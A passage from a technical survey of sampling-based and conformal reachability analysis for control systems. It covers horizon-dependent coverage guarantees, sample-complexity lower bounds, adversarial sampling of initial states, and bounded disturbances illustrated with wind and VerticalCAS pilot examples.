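The single score needs 19 trajectories for any horizon, but a longer horizon requires longer trajectories, raises the threshold and usually widens the sets. The threshold rises because the score is a maximum over all steps, and adding a step can raise that maximum but never lower it. For example, if the 12 errors at each step are independent, normally distributed and scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the 95% threshold is 2.9 for one step, 3.9 for 50 steps and 4.5 for 500.

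That growth is slow. The errors themselves can grow much faster, because the plant carries each disturbance forward. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, give a bound on how far a noisy trajectory strays from its noise-free counterpart at step k. In the notation used here, the distance is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at most

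√( σ² · (L²ᵏ − 1)/(L² − 1) · (a·n + b·ln(1/ε)) )

where σ measures the noise, a and b are constants, and L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. With L = 0.9, the bound at step 50 is 2.3 times its value at step 1 and hardly grows afterwards. With L = 1.1, it is 256 times larger at step 50 and about 30,000 times larger at step 100.

The formula also shows that the union bound need not be overly conservative. Replacing ε with ε/K adds only b·ln K under the root, so the bound loosens little over moderate horizons when L and the type of noise are known. If only data are available, an analyst must observe enough trajectories to see events of probability ε/(nK). Liu and colleagues point out that the union bound fails in continuous time because there are infinitely many instants. A single score still works in continuous time. *Statistical Guarantees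 in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) takes the supremum of the error over an interval from 0 to T, and its guarantee ends at T.

Thousands of steps can amount to only a few seconds of operation. The last row of the table is an experiment from *PCA-DDReach*, which divides the horizon into segments and uses a small network for each, but a single score for all of them. The experiment's quadcopter flowpipe spans 4,501 steps, or 4.5 seconds of flight at 1,000 steps per second, with 99.99% coverage from 20,000 calibration trajectories. A second experiment, on a car powertrain with 27 state variables, covers 4,000 steps, or two seconds.

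Sensor noise can also reintroduce dependence on the horizon. Huang and colleagues consider measurements whose noise exceeds a known limit with probability αᵥ at each step. The noise must stay within that limit at all K + 1 measurements, so they subtract (K + 1)αᵥ from the coverage. If 0.1% of readings exceed the limit, a trajectory of 50 steps has 51 measurements, and the coverage falls by 5.1 percentage points. The number of samples needed for geometric accuracy can grow exponentially with the horizon, and *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) studies when coverage implies geometric accuracy.

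### Joining windows and recalculating

A flowpipe calibrated for a five-second window may not be valid when reused for later windows of a longer flight, because those windows can begin in different states. In the benchmark, a successful climb leaves the quadrotor above its starting box, so the second window begins in a state that the calibration distribution never produced, and the first flowpipe gives no information about what happens from there.

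Even if every window ends inside the starting box, coverage depends on how the states are distributed within it. Suppose the calibration starts were uniform over six coordinates, and the previous window leaves the state uniformly distributed over the middle half of each range. The new starts fill 1/64 of the box, so the miss probability there can be 64 times the calibrated average. For a window with ε = 0.001, the guaranteed coverage then falls to 93.6%. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) avoids this mismatch by calibrating on an invariant measure, a distribution of states that the dynamics leave unchanged. Every window then starts from the same distribution, so the engineer can add up the miss probabilities. The method does not apply to takeoff, because the system must already have settled into that distribution.

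Many controllers replan at every step from the latest measurement. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) calibrates an interval for the unknown dynamics at each step, then computes the states reachable under those intervals. A guarantee over K steps still requires either splitting the error budget across the steps or calibrating a single score for the whole trajectory. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) splits the budget for a controller that plans with a learned model. Its theorem assumes that the error at every step of the controlled run is exchangeable with the calibration errors. This is a strong assumption because the calibrated threshold affects where the controller steers the system, so the states visited may differ from those in the calibration data.

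In a linear system with suitable feedback, the deviation from the plan does not depend on the plan. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) uses this property to control an inverted pendulum. The controller plans 20 steps ahead and replans at every step, while one conformal region covers the deviation over the full 100-step run. In a test with measurement noise, 92.3% of new error trajectories stayed inside the region, against a target of 90%.

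### Thresholds that adapt during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the fixed horizon and the assumption of exchangeable data. At each step k it uses the score at level 1 − aₖ as the threshold, and then updates

aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + γ(ε − mₖ)

where mₖ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers a and widens the next set, while a covered step narrows it slightly. (*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) describes the update the wrong way round, with a larger region after a covered step.)

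Over T steps, the updates change a by a total of γ(εT − number of misses). But a stays within or close to the range from 0 to 1, because when a is below 0 the set is the whole space and cannot miss, and when a is above 1 the set is empty and always misses. The method therefore guarantees, for any data, that the share of misses differs from ε by at most about 1/(γT). With γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the difference over 10,000 steps is below one percentage point.

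This argument does not control when the misses occur. Sets that contain the state for 95 steps and miss it for the next five would also have an average coverage of 95%. Cleaveland and colleagues consider such guarantees insufficient for applications like self-driving cars. They are right when the claim is about safety, because a vehicle that leaves its set near an obstacle can collide with it, however good the coverage was earlier.

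### Tests that remain valid at every step

Sequential statistics offers a stronger online guarantee. In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) start a controller with a safety margin known to be large enough and test smaller margins while it runs. For each candidate margin, they keep a running number E, which begins at 1. In their example, they multiply E by 1.05 after each step in which the model error stays within the margin and by 0.55 after each step in which it does not. If the true risk of exceeding the margin were always 10% or more, E would not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it would reach 20 with probability at most 5%, however long the test ran. If the error stays within the margin for the first 62 steps, E passes 20 and the controller may adopt the smaller margin.

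The engineer may look at E after every step, whereas the holdout method requires a sample size fixed in advance. However, the certificate concerns the risk at some point in the past, so to apply it to the next step, Trakas and colleagues need a bound on how much the risk may have increased since. Their result also bounds the risk per step, but conditional on everything that has happened so far, so the bounds can be multiplied even when the steps are dependent. A 1% risk per step gives a probability of at least 36.6% minus δ over 100 steps, where δ is the probability of a false certificate. This is better than the union bound's zero but far below the 99% for a single step.

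Two other results from 2026 are "anytime-valid" or "any-stage-valid" in narrower senses. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds for all calibration set sizes at once. This suits a fleet operator who keeps adding flights to the calibration set, but it does not extend the horizon of any flight. *COINS* (2026) deals with repeated predictions of a single outcome, such as a landing position predicted at each stage of the approach. Its coverage holds at whichever planned stage the user decides to stop.

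None of these methods produces a fixed, bounded set that a noisy system stays in forever. If the noise is Gaussian in every state variable, no such set exists, because the probability of leaving at each step never falls below some positive value. An engineer can keep the total failure probability within ε by allowing successive time windows failure probabilities of ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on. For ε = 0.05, the tenth window alone would need 20,479 calibration trajectories, and the sets would have to keep growing.

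### From trajectories to hours and missions

Safety requirements are usually stated per hour of operation. A common limit for catastrophic failures in aviation is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. An hour contains 360 trajectories of 10 seconds, so the limit is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹² per trajectory. Coverage of 99.99% over five seconds allows 0.072 departures per hour, or about one every 14 hours, because an hour contains 720 such windows. These figures are upper limits on the failure rate, and they assume that the miss probability holds for every window, including those that start where the previous one ended.

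The arithmetic for missions is the same as for time steps. If each of 100 independent missions stays inside its flowpipe with probability 99%, all of them do with probability 36.6%, and the expected number of misses is one. If 99% is only marginal coverage, the missions' outcomes are dependent because they share the same calibration data. For example, if the threshold is the highest of 99 calibration scores, all 100 missions stay inside exactly when the highest of the 199 calibration and mission scores belongs to the calibration set, which has probability 99/199, or 49.7%.

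To raise that probability to 95%, the engineer needs 1,900 calibration missions, since 1,900/2,000 = 0.95. Treating each series of 100 missions as one long trajectory requires the same total, because the single score needs 19 trajectories of 100 missions each.

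## Proofs of how much a sampled reachable set can miss

A computed set can leave out very little probability and still miss states far outside it. Suppose the quadrotor's flights end at altitudes between 0.95 and 3 meters, but only one start in a million leads to an altitude above 1.05 meters. A computed set from 0.95 to 1.05 meters then has a miss probability of one in a million. This set lies within the altitude range that the benchmark requires, although the quadrotor can end up almost two meters above that range.

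The Hausdorff distance measures this error in space, as the greatest distance from any point of either set to the nearest point of the other. In the example it is 1.95 meters, the distance from the reachable altitude of 3 meters to the top of the computed set. A computed set from 0.95 to 4 meters contains every flight, so its miss probability is zero, but its Hausdorff distance is 1 meter because its top is 1 meter above the highest altitude the quadrotor can reach. The measure therefore penalizes both omitting reachable states, which is dangerous, and including unreachable ones, which can make a safe system look unsafe.

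### From probability to distance

A coverage guarantee bounds the distance from reachable states to the computed set only if no part of the reachable set is too improbable. Suppose every ball of radius r around a reachable state has probability at least q. If a reachable state were more than r away from the computed set, the set would miss the whole ball around that state, so its miss probability would be at least q. Therefore, if the miss probability is at most ε and ε is below q, every reachable state is within r of the computed set.

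*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* gives three assumptions that guarantee such a q for a system ẋ = F(x) without disturbances:

- Every point of the initial set X₀ lies in some ball of radius r₀ that fits inside X₀. This rules out thin spikes, and it means that X₀ fills at least 1/2ⁿ of any smaller ball around any of its points.
- The dynamics are L-Lipschitz, so the velocities at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. Over a time T, two trajectories can then move apart by at most a factor of e^(LT).
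- The sampling density is everywhere at least ρ times the density of a uniform distribution over X₀.

To end within r of a given reachable state, a trajectory only has to start within r·e^(−LT) of that state's own starting point. If R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as X₀, this gives

q = ρ · 2⁻ⁿ · (r / (e^(LT) R))ⁿ

The upper bound on the number of samples follows from a covering argument. Cover the reachable set with balls of radius r/2. If every ball contains at least one sampled final state, every reachable state is within r of a sample. The probability that a particular ball stays empty falls exponentially with N, and a union bound over all the balls shows that, with confidence 1 − δ, none stays empty if

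N ≥ (4ⁿ/ρ) (e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ [ ln( 8ⁿ (e^(LT) R/r)ⁿ ) + ln(1/δ) ]

This limits how much any computed set containing all the samples can miss. The shape drawn around the samples determines how many unreachable states the set includes. The samples alone include none, balls of radius h around them extend at most h beyond the reachable set, and their convex hull fills in any hollows in the reachable set.

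### Two systems that the samples cannot tell apart

A cleverer estimator might need far fewer samples, so the paper also proves a lower bound for every estimator that sees only the final states of N independent trajectories. If

N < ½ (e^(LT) R/(2r))ⁿ ln(1/(2δ))

then for some system that meets the assumptions, the estimator's Hausdorff error exceeds r with probability greater than δ.

The proof uses two systems with the same dynamics, which enlarge all distances by a factor of e^(LT). Each system starts from a ball with a small spherical hole in it, and only the position of the hole differs. The hole's initial radius is slightly more than 2r·e^(−LT), so by time T it grows to slightly more than 2r. The two reachable sets are then more than 2r apart in Hausdorff distance, so no estimate can be within r of both.

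We can tell which system produced a sample only if the sample starts where the other system has its hole. A uniformly drawn sample does so with probability p ≈ (2r/(e^(LT) R))ⁿ. With probability (1 − p)ᴺ, none of the N samples starts there, and both systems produce the same data. The estimator must then return the same set for both, which is wrong for at least one. Its probability of failure is therefore at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ for one of the two systems. Keeping this below δ requires on the order of 1/p samples.

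For n = 12, LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound is about 4.6 × 10¹³ samples. A computer simulating a million trajectories per second would take almost a year and a half to generate them. Yet 59 trajectories are enough for 95% coverage with the same confidence in any dimension.

Both numbers are right because they concern different questions. The 59 trajectories guarantee that the set misses at most 5% of the probability. In the two-system example, the region that distinguishes the systems has a probability of only 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a set would have to omit two trillion regions that improbable to miss 5%. The dimension matters for distance because a small region's share of the volume shrinks rapidly as the dimension grows. A cube one tenth as wide as another fills 1% of it in two dimensions and a trillionth of it in twelve.

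The true worst-case requirement may be much higher than 4.6 × 10¹³. With ρ = 1, the upper bound for the same example is 1.8 × 10²⁶. The paper describes the two bounds as matching up to logarithmic factors, but this holds only when the dimension is fixed, because they also differ by a factor of 2³ⁿ⁺¹, about 10¹¹ for 12 states.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed to guarantee that an estimate both contains every reachable state and is tight to within r. An engineer who needs only containment could use a ball without any hole, which contains both reachable sets, and draw no samples.

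*Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to initial sets with corners. The first version excludes boxes, the usual initial sets in benchmarks, because no ball inside a box touches its corner. The extension requires only that X₀ fill at least a fraction κ of every small ball centred on one of its points. At the corner of an n-dimensional box this fraction is 1/2ⁿ. The two hard systems now start from a body with two pointed tips, one of which is cut off, and the samples rarely show which. An estimate omits reachable states if it leaves out the remaining tip, and includes unreachable ones if it contains both tips. The new lower bound contains the factor 1/(ρκ), so for κ = 1/4,096 and ρ = 1 the 12-state example requires at least 1.9 × 10¹⁷ samples.

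### Tests of shape, density and horizon

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* uses two-dimensional simulations to show how each assumption affects the error. In one test, the dynamics stretched one coordinate by a factor of eᵀ and left the other unchanged. The initial sets were a disk, an equilateral triangle and the same triangle with rounded corners, all with equal areas. The estimate was the convex hull of the sampled final states. With 1,000 samples, the error rose slowly at first as T increased, then roughly in proportion to eᵀ. The triangle generally had the largest error and the disk the smallest.

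Liu and colleagues then varied the angle of the corner. For every shape with ordinary corners, the error fell roughly as N^(−1/2), the rate the theory predicts for two dimensions. A sharp corner raised the error without slowing this decline. With 100,000 samples, a triangle with a 7.5-degree tip had 1.7 times the error of a disk. The error fell more slowly, at about N^(−1/3), for a cusp, which narrows so quickly toward its point that no positive κ exists.

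The sampling density can matter more than the shape. In another test in the first version, the starting states came from the same disk under three distributions. One was uniform, and the other two had densities that fell toward the edge in proportion to the second or fourth power of the distance from it. After a million samples, a Christoffel-function estimate had an average error of 0.007 for the uniform distribution, 0.06 for the second power and 0.18 for the fourth.

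Sampling starting states from a normal distribution can make the upper bound much larger. If each of six coordinates follows a normal distribution cut off at three standard deviations, the density in the corners of the box is only 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the uniform density. This ratio is ρ, and a value this small multiplies the upper bound by almost three billion.

### Adversarial sampling

Most random trajectories end well inside the reachable set and reveal nothing about its boundary. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, therefore proposed adversarial sampling, which uses earlier samples to look for more extreme ones. The algorithm first simulates a batch of random starts and computes the center c and covariance matrix of the final states. It then measures how unusual each final state x is by

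(x − c)ᵀ Q (x − c)

where Q is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Following the gradient of this quantity back through the simulator, the algorithm moves each start in the direction that makes its final state more unusual. If a start leaves the permitted set, the algorithm projects it back. It then simulates the new starts and takes the convex hull of all the final states. The same procedure can also adjust uncertain parameters and disturbances.

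Lew and Pavone prove that the convex hull of purely random samples converges to the convex hull of the reachable set if every neighborhood of a reachable state has positive probability, but their proof gives no rate of convergence. If the reachable set is convex, the hull of a finite sample always lies inside it, so any error is a dangerous underestimate of the set. In one demonstration, a planner used 100 samples and one adversarial step to plan a route past three obstacles for a spacecraft with 13 state variables in 875 milliseconds. Lew and Pavone acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the route's safety for all possible parameters.

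*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* compared adversarial with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds a joint angle and a joint velocity, so the arms have 4, 6 and 8 states. A weak conventional controller, with no neural network, tracked a reference motion for one second from starting errors of up to about 0.1 in each state. If a plot of log error against log N has slope −s, halving the error takes 2^(1/s) times as many samples.

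| States | Slope, uniform | Samples to halve the error | Slope, adversarial | Samples to halve the error | Worst-case theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.28 | 12 times | −0.35 | 7 times | 16 times |
| 6 | −0.21 | 27 times | −0.27 | 13 times | 64 times |
| 8 | −0.17 | 65 times | −0.22 | 23 times | 256 times |

The arms did better than the worst case, but each added link increased the number of samples needed for a given accuracy under both sampling schemes. The paper concludes that adversarial sampling improves constants and leaves the scaling unchanged. But its slopes are steeper with adversarial sampling, which suggests that the scaling also improves somewhat, at least up to the 3,000 samples tested. Adversarial sampling still needs more samples as the dimension grows. The lower bound doesn't show whether this is unavoidable, because it assumes independent samples and adversarial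 samples depend on one another.

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a modified setup and obtained steeper slopes: −0.33, −0.25 and −0.22 for uniform sampling, and −0.42, −0.29 and −0.23 for adversarial sampling. The benefit of adversarial sampling is less certain in higher dimensions. At 3,000 samples, it reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31% in the first experiment, and by 59%, 21% and 13% in the second. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues moved the starts without using the simulator's gradient, which may explain part of the difference. With 100 samples or fewer, adversarial sampling made the error slightly larger in that experiment, because half of the samples were altered copies of existing starts.

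### Padded convex hulls

The convex hull of the sampled final states tends to be too small, but an engineer who knows how sensitive the final state is to the starting state can correct for this. Lew, Janson and colleagues pad the hull by a fixed distance in all directions (*A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, 2021). They prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the padded hull contains every reachable state, and the unpadded hull is within the padding distance of the reachable set's true convex hull.

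The only randomness in this guarantee comes from drawing the samples. If the draw is good, the set contains every reachable state, so the guarantee has no coverage probability. The proof needs a Lipschitz constant for the map from initial to final states and enough samples near the boundary of the initial set. It also assumes that every point on the boundary of the reachable set is reached from the boundary of the initial set.

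Their example is a linear plant with two states and a small neural controller. Assuming a Lipschitz constant of 1, they calculate that 1,400 samples on the boundary of the starting rectangle suffice for a padding of 0.02 with 99.99% confidence. The size of this number comes from the covering argument. If the boundary consists of 100 short stretches and each receives 1% of the samples on average, the probability that at least one stretch receives no samples is at most 100 × 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.00008.

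Sampling only the boundary reduces the dimension of the set to be covered by one, which helps much more with two states than with twelve. In high dimensions, smoothness helps more. *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set* (2023) proves that for initial sets with smooth boundaries, under suitable conditions, the error shrinks with the square of the spacing between boundary samples. Halving the error for 12 states then takes about 45 (2^5.5) times as many samples, compared with 4,096 times under the general bound.

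These results concern the convex hull of the reachable set, which may be much larger than the set itself. If all trajectories curve around an obstacle, the hull can contain the obstacle even though no trajectory touches it. The padded hull is still a valid enclosure, but an engineer cannot use it to prove that the system avoids the obstacle.

### Where fewer samples may suffice

The lower bound describes the worst system in a class, and many systems are easier. A system can move quickly while its trajectories converge, but a bound based on the constant L assumes that all fast motion drives them apart. Liu and colleagues replace L with a one-sided constant μ, which bounds the rate at which the distance between two trajectories can grow and is negative if they always approach each other. They tested a planar system that spirals inward, with L ≈ 4.1 and μ = −1. Over two units of time, a bound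 based on L allows the error to grow 3,800-fold, but the measured error fell to 13% of its initial value. The number of samples needed for an accuracy of 0.03 in 95% of trials fell from about 30,000 at the start to about 100 at T = 2.75.

A stabilizing controller can have this effect, and in the first robot-arm experiment the error grew only slowly with time. But the upper bound still depends on dimension even when distances shrink. For a 12-dimensional starting cube with R/r = 10, the bound is 1.8 × 10²⁶ if distances can grow by a factor of e, and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ if they shrink by that factor.

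A disconnected starting set limits how far contraction can reduce the number of samples required. When Liu and colleagues started the spiral system from nine separate small squares, the number fell to 45 and stayed there for a long stretch of the horizon. By then one sample could represent a whole square, but the data still had to include at least one from each.

Systems that expand in only a few directions also need fewer samples than the worst case. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* argues that, for smooth dynamics, the number of samples a particular system needs depends roughly on how much the flow expands volume. If the flow stretches only one of 12 directions by a factor of e and leaves the rest unchanged, the volume grows by e instead of e¹², which reduces the estimated number of samples by a factor of about 60,000.

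The quadrotor benchmark has the advantage that its starting box is only six-dimensional. The box has no volume in 12 dimensions, so the theorems do not cover it as stated, but the two-system argument works equally well within six dimensions. With the same values of LT, R/r and δ, it gives a lower bound of about 7 million samples, which is feasible in simulation but far too many for real flights.

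The engineer also usually knows the initial set. The two systems in the proof differ only in where they start, so anyone who knows X₀ can tell them apart immediately. Liu and colleagues therefore exclude methods that use both X₀ and the dynamics. But knowing X₀ alone does not make exhaustive sampling practical. In the 12-state example, a grid would need at least 1.6 × 10¹⁷ points to place a start within r·e^(−LT) of every point of X₀. Any large reduction in samples has to come from what the engineer knows about the dynamics.

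The theorems also don't cover inputs that someone can choose freely at every moment, but for a different reason. The reachable set then includes every state that some input sequence can lead to, and the most extreme states may come from sequences that random sampling almost never produces. If an extreme state requires an input in the top tenth of its range at each of 50 steps, a sequence sampled independently and uniformly has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of meeting that requirement.

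Knowing the system's equations can make this search much smaller. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) shows that, for a class of smooth systems with bounded disturbances, it is enough to search over initial directions. For each direction, the method solves an extended differential equation that also determines the most extreme disturbance at every moment. The convex hull of the resulting states, taken over all directions, is exactly the convex hull of the reachable set. For a system with n state variables, the directions form a sphere of n − 1 dimensions, so the search becomes harder with more state variables but does not grow with the number of time steps. The main theorem requires as many independent disturbances as state variables. It also requires dynamics with continuous derivatives, so it does not apply directly to controllers built from the common ReLU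 units, whose output has kinks.

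## Bounded disturbances that have no known probabilities

Engineers often know how large a disturbance can get without knowing how often each value occurs. A data sheet may list a sensor's maximum error as 2 centimeters, and an operating manual may prohibit flight in winds above 10 meters per second, but neither limit comes with a probability. This kind of uncertainty is called nondeterministic, while uncertainty that follows a probability distribution is called stochastic. A sound method can use the range directly, but a statistical method needs simulated trajectories, so the analyst has to pick a disturbance value at every step. Picking values at random means choosing a distribution, and the resulting guarantee applies to that distribution.

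### What "distribution-free" means

Papers on conformal prediction and scenario optimization often call their guarantees distribution-free. This means that the proof holds for any distribution P, so the analyst does not have to know P. New trajectories must still come from the same P as the data.

An analyst could impose the stronger requirement that coverage be at least 1 − ε under every distribution on the permitted range. Only a sound bound meets this requirement. For each permitted start and sequence of disturbances, one of those distributions always produces that start and sequence. Under that distribution, coverage is 1 if the set contains the resulting trajectory and 0 otherwise, so the set must contain every permitted trajectory.

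### Fifty steps of wind

A vehicle that drifts sideways in the wind shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Its position changes according to

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1 w(k)

where the wind w(k) can take any value between −1 and 1. If the vehicle starts at 0 and the wind blows at full strength in one direction for 50 steps, it ends at 5, which is the exact worst case.

Suppose the analyst instead draws each w(k) independently and uniformly from the range. The gusts then mostly cancel, and the final position has a standard deviation of only 0.41. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded variables can stray from its mean, gives

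P( x(50) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (50 × 0.2²) ) = exp(−t²)

For t = 4.5 the bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, and the exact probability is smaller. The highest final position in a million simulated runs would be about 2. Sampling would therefore make 4.5 look like an extremely safe limit, although any steady wind above 0.9 pushes the final position past it.

Other distributions on the same range give very different answers:

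| How the analyst draws the wind | Standard deviation of x(50) | Probability that x(50) exceeds 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, new value every step | 0.41 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Either −1 or 1, new value every step | 0.71 | 1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Uniform, new value every 10 steps | 1.29 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Uniform, new value every 25 steps | 2.04 | 0.5% |
| Uniform, one value for the whole run | 2.89 | 5% |

In every row except the second, the wind at any single moment has the same uniform distribution. These rows differ only in how persistent the wind is, which changes the probability from practically zero to one in twenty. An analyst who compared a simulator's wind speeds with weather records one reading at a time would not notice the difference.

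A neural controller can have the same weakness. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) trained a network to steer a Zeppelin under uniformly sampled wind. It performed very well on average, but their verification tool proved it unsafe in large parts of its input space, because unlikely winds could make it fail. They report finding the flaw only through verification.

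### A pilot who may choose

Human choices can also be disturbances with no known probabilities. In VerticalCAS, a benchmark based on an aircraft collision avoidance system, nine small neural networks issue advice such as "climb" or "do not descend" once per second, and the pilot decides how hard to accelerate in response. The controller fails if the two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically.

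Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues introduced this version of the problem in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2020). In their version, a pilot advised to climb may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. They reduced this interval to three values, g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, without assigning them probabilities. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the pilot's aircraft, which is descending toward it.

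When the initial climb rate is −22.5 feet per second, whether the aircraft stay at least 100 feet apart depends on the pilot's acceleration. Akintunde and colleagues found a failure in which the network advises a climb every second and the pilot always responds with g/4, which leaves the aircraft 97.7 feet apart after three seconds. In the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues report results for two pilots who each follow a fixed rule, because some tools cannot handle all the possible choices efficiently. CORA and CROWN-Reach both verify the controller when the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, and find a violation when the pilot always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. JuliaReach analyzed only the middle choice, so its table lists this initial climb rate as verified. According to the benchmark's equations, the pilot who chooses the middle acceleration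 clears the 100-foot limit by less than 3 feet.

An analyst could replace the fixed pilot with a random one. The table below follows from the same equations, assuming the starting separation is uniformly distributed and the network advises a climb in each of the first three seconds.

| How the pilot picks an acceleration | Share of encounters within 100 feet after three seconds |
|---|---|
| Always the middle value | 0% |
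| Anywhere in the interval, new choice every second | 0.7% |
| One of the three values, new choice every second | 4.7% |
| Anywhere in the interval, same choice throughout | 5.4% |
| One of the three values, same choice throughout | 19% |
| Always g/4 | 57% |

Random simulation would expose this failure quickly, unlike the one in the wind example. Even at a failure rate of 0.7%, 400 encounters would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But the failure rate depends on how the analyst thinks pilots behave, and the benchmark contains no information about their behavior. With ε = 0.05, a computed set could leave out every failure under the second and third rows and still satisfy its guarantee.

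### Harsher samples and searches

The simplest remedy is to sample more extreme or more persistent disturbances. For the drifting vehicle in the table, persistence helps far more than extreme values. But a constant disturbance is not the worst case for every system. If the vehicle's position changed sign at every step, so that x(k+1) = −x(k) + 0.1 w(k), a constant wind could never move it further than 0.1, while a wind that alternated between −1 and 1 would still drive it to a distance of 5. In the competition's unicycle benchmark, JuliaReach simplifies a bounded disturbance to an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover disturbances that vary over time.

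An analyst can mix several kinds of wind, but ε then applies to the mixture as a whole. If 1% of the simulated runs have a steady extreme wind, a set with ε = 0.01 may omit all of those runs. Calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of wind and using the largest avoids this, but it requires a full calibration set for each kind. It still gives no guarantee for kinds of wind that the analyst did not include.

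Another option is to search for the worst disturbance, for instance by adversarial sampling. A violation found this way proves that the model is unsafe, however unlikely the violation is. If the search finds nothing, the system may still be unsafe unless the search was exhaustive. Akintunde and colleagues searched exhaustively, but with three choices per second, the number of cases grows to 3ᵏ after k seconds. Their parallel check found no failure from a climb rate of −19.5, and took 0.6 seconds for one step and 13 minutes for six. Ten steps would involve 59,049 cases, and 50 steps about 7 × 10²³.

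### Separating the random part from the bounded part

Many disturbances are partly random. Wind, for example, may consist of a steady component that the engineer can only bound and gusts whose statistics are well known. Suppose the drifting vehicle's wind is w(k) = b(k) + g(k), where b(k) can be anything between −0.5 and 0.5 and the gusts g(k) are independent and uniform over the same range. The bounded part can move the vehicle by at most 2.5, so the vehicle can pass 4.5 only if the gusts contribute more than 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. This bound holds for every possible b, including one that reacts to the gusts.

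The two contributions add up here because the system is linear. In a neural control loop they interact, since the network responds to both. An analyst can still sample only the gusts and, for each sampled sequence, compute a sound bound over all permitted values of the bounded disturbance b. Each sample's score is then the worst that any permitted b could produce. With 59 such samples, the largest score gives a set that, with 95% confidence, contains all the trajectories for at least 95% of gust sequences. This method requires a sound reachability computation for every sample, and its result is somewhat pessimistic because it allows b to depend on future gusts.

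Models that combine bounded and random uncertainty exist mainly for linear systems. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) studies systems whose coefficients vary within bounds while random noise acts on the state. One of its two methods takes the worst case over the range of the coefficients, and the other averages over the coefficients. Which method gives the smaller set depends on the probability level, so the worst-case method is not always more conservative. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) starts from a cautious model with a bounded part and a Gaussian part and uses data to refine both. The resulting sets are much smaller than those from a purely bounded model.

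The separation is reliable only to the extent that the assumptions about the random part hold. *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances* (Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini, 2025) requires independent disturbances with zero mean and known covariance. A steady wind has a nonzero mean during the flight and its values are not independent, so an engineer would have to model it separately before using the method.

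### Ranges of probabilities

Between a single distribution and a bare range lie imprecise probabilities, which describe uncertainty by a whole set of distributions. The analyst then looks for the highest failure probability that any of them allows. For the drifting vehicle, the engineer might know only that the wind's average at each step, given everything that has happened so far, lies between −m and m. The wind can then push the vehicle by up to 5m on average, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent steps covers the rest:

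P( x(50) ≥ 4.5 ) ≤ exp( −(4.5 − 5m)² ), for m below 0.9

This gives a bound that weakens gradually as the engineer claims to know less. It is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for m = 0, 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ for m = 0.2 and 1.8% for m = 0.5. At m = 0.9 it reaches 1 and provides no guarantee.

An interval Markov model applies the same idea to a system with finitely many states and gives each transition a range of probabilities. If a VerticalCAS pilot picks g/4 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 each second, whatever happened before, the chance of three such choices in a row is at most 0.4³, or 6.4%. For longer horizons, an algorithm works backward from the unsafe states and, at each step, uses the permitted probabilities that make failure most likely. A continuous system must first be divided into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the state dimension.

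Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, use a related calculation on a version of VerticalCAS. They assign exact probabilities to the accelerations, and uncertainty without probabilities enters only through the division into cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every piece of advice the network might give there. The bound on the failure probability of a cell c is then

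V(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max V(c′)

where a ranges over the possible advice, pᵢ is the probability of the i-th outcome, and c′ ranges over the cells that this outcome could lead to. The calculation averages over the accelerations and takes the worst case over everything else.

After about ten days of computation on nine processor cores, Katz and colleagues could guarantee a near-collision probability below 6.05% from any state 40 seconds before the aircraft meet. They state that this guarantee holds for their model of the dynamics. In most situations, the model assumes that the pilot accelerates the wrong way with probability 20%, independently each second, so the chance of three wrong responses in a row is 0.8%. But if a pilot who misunderstands the advice stays confused for three seconds, that chance could be as high as 20% with the same error rate per second.

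### Stochastic games

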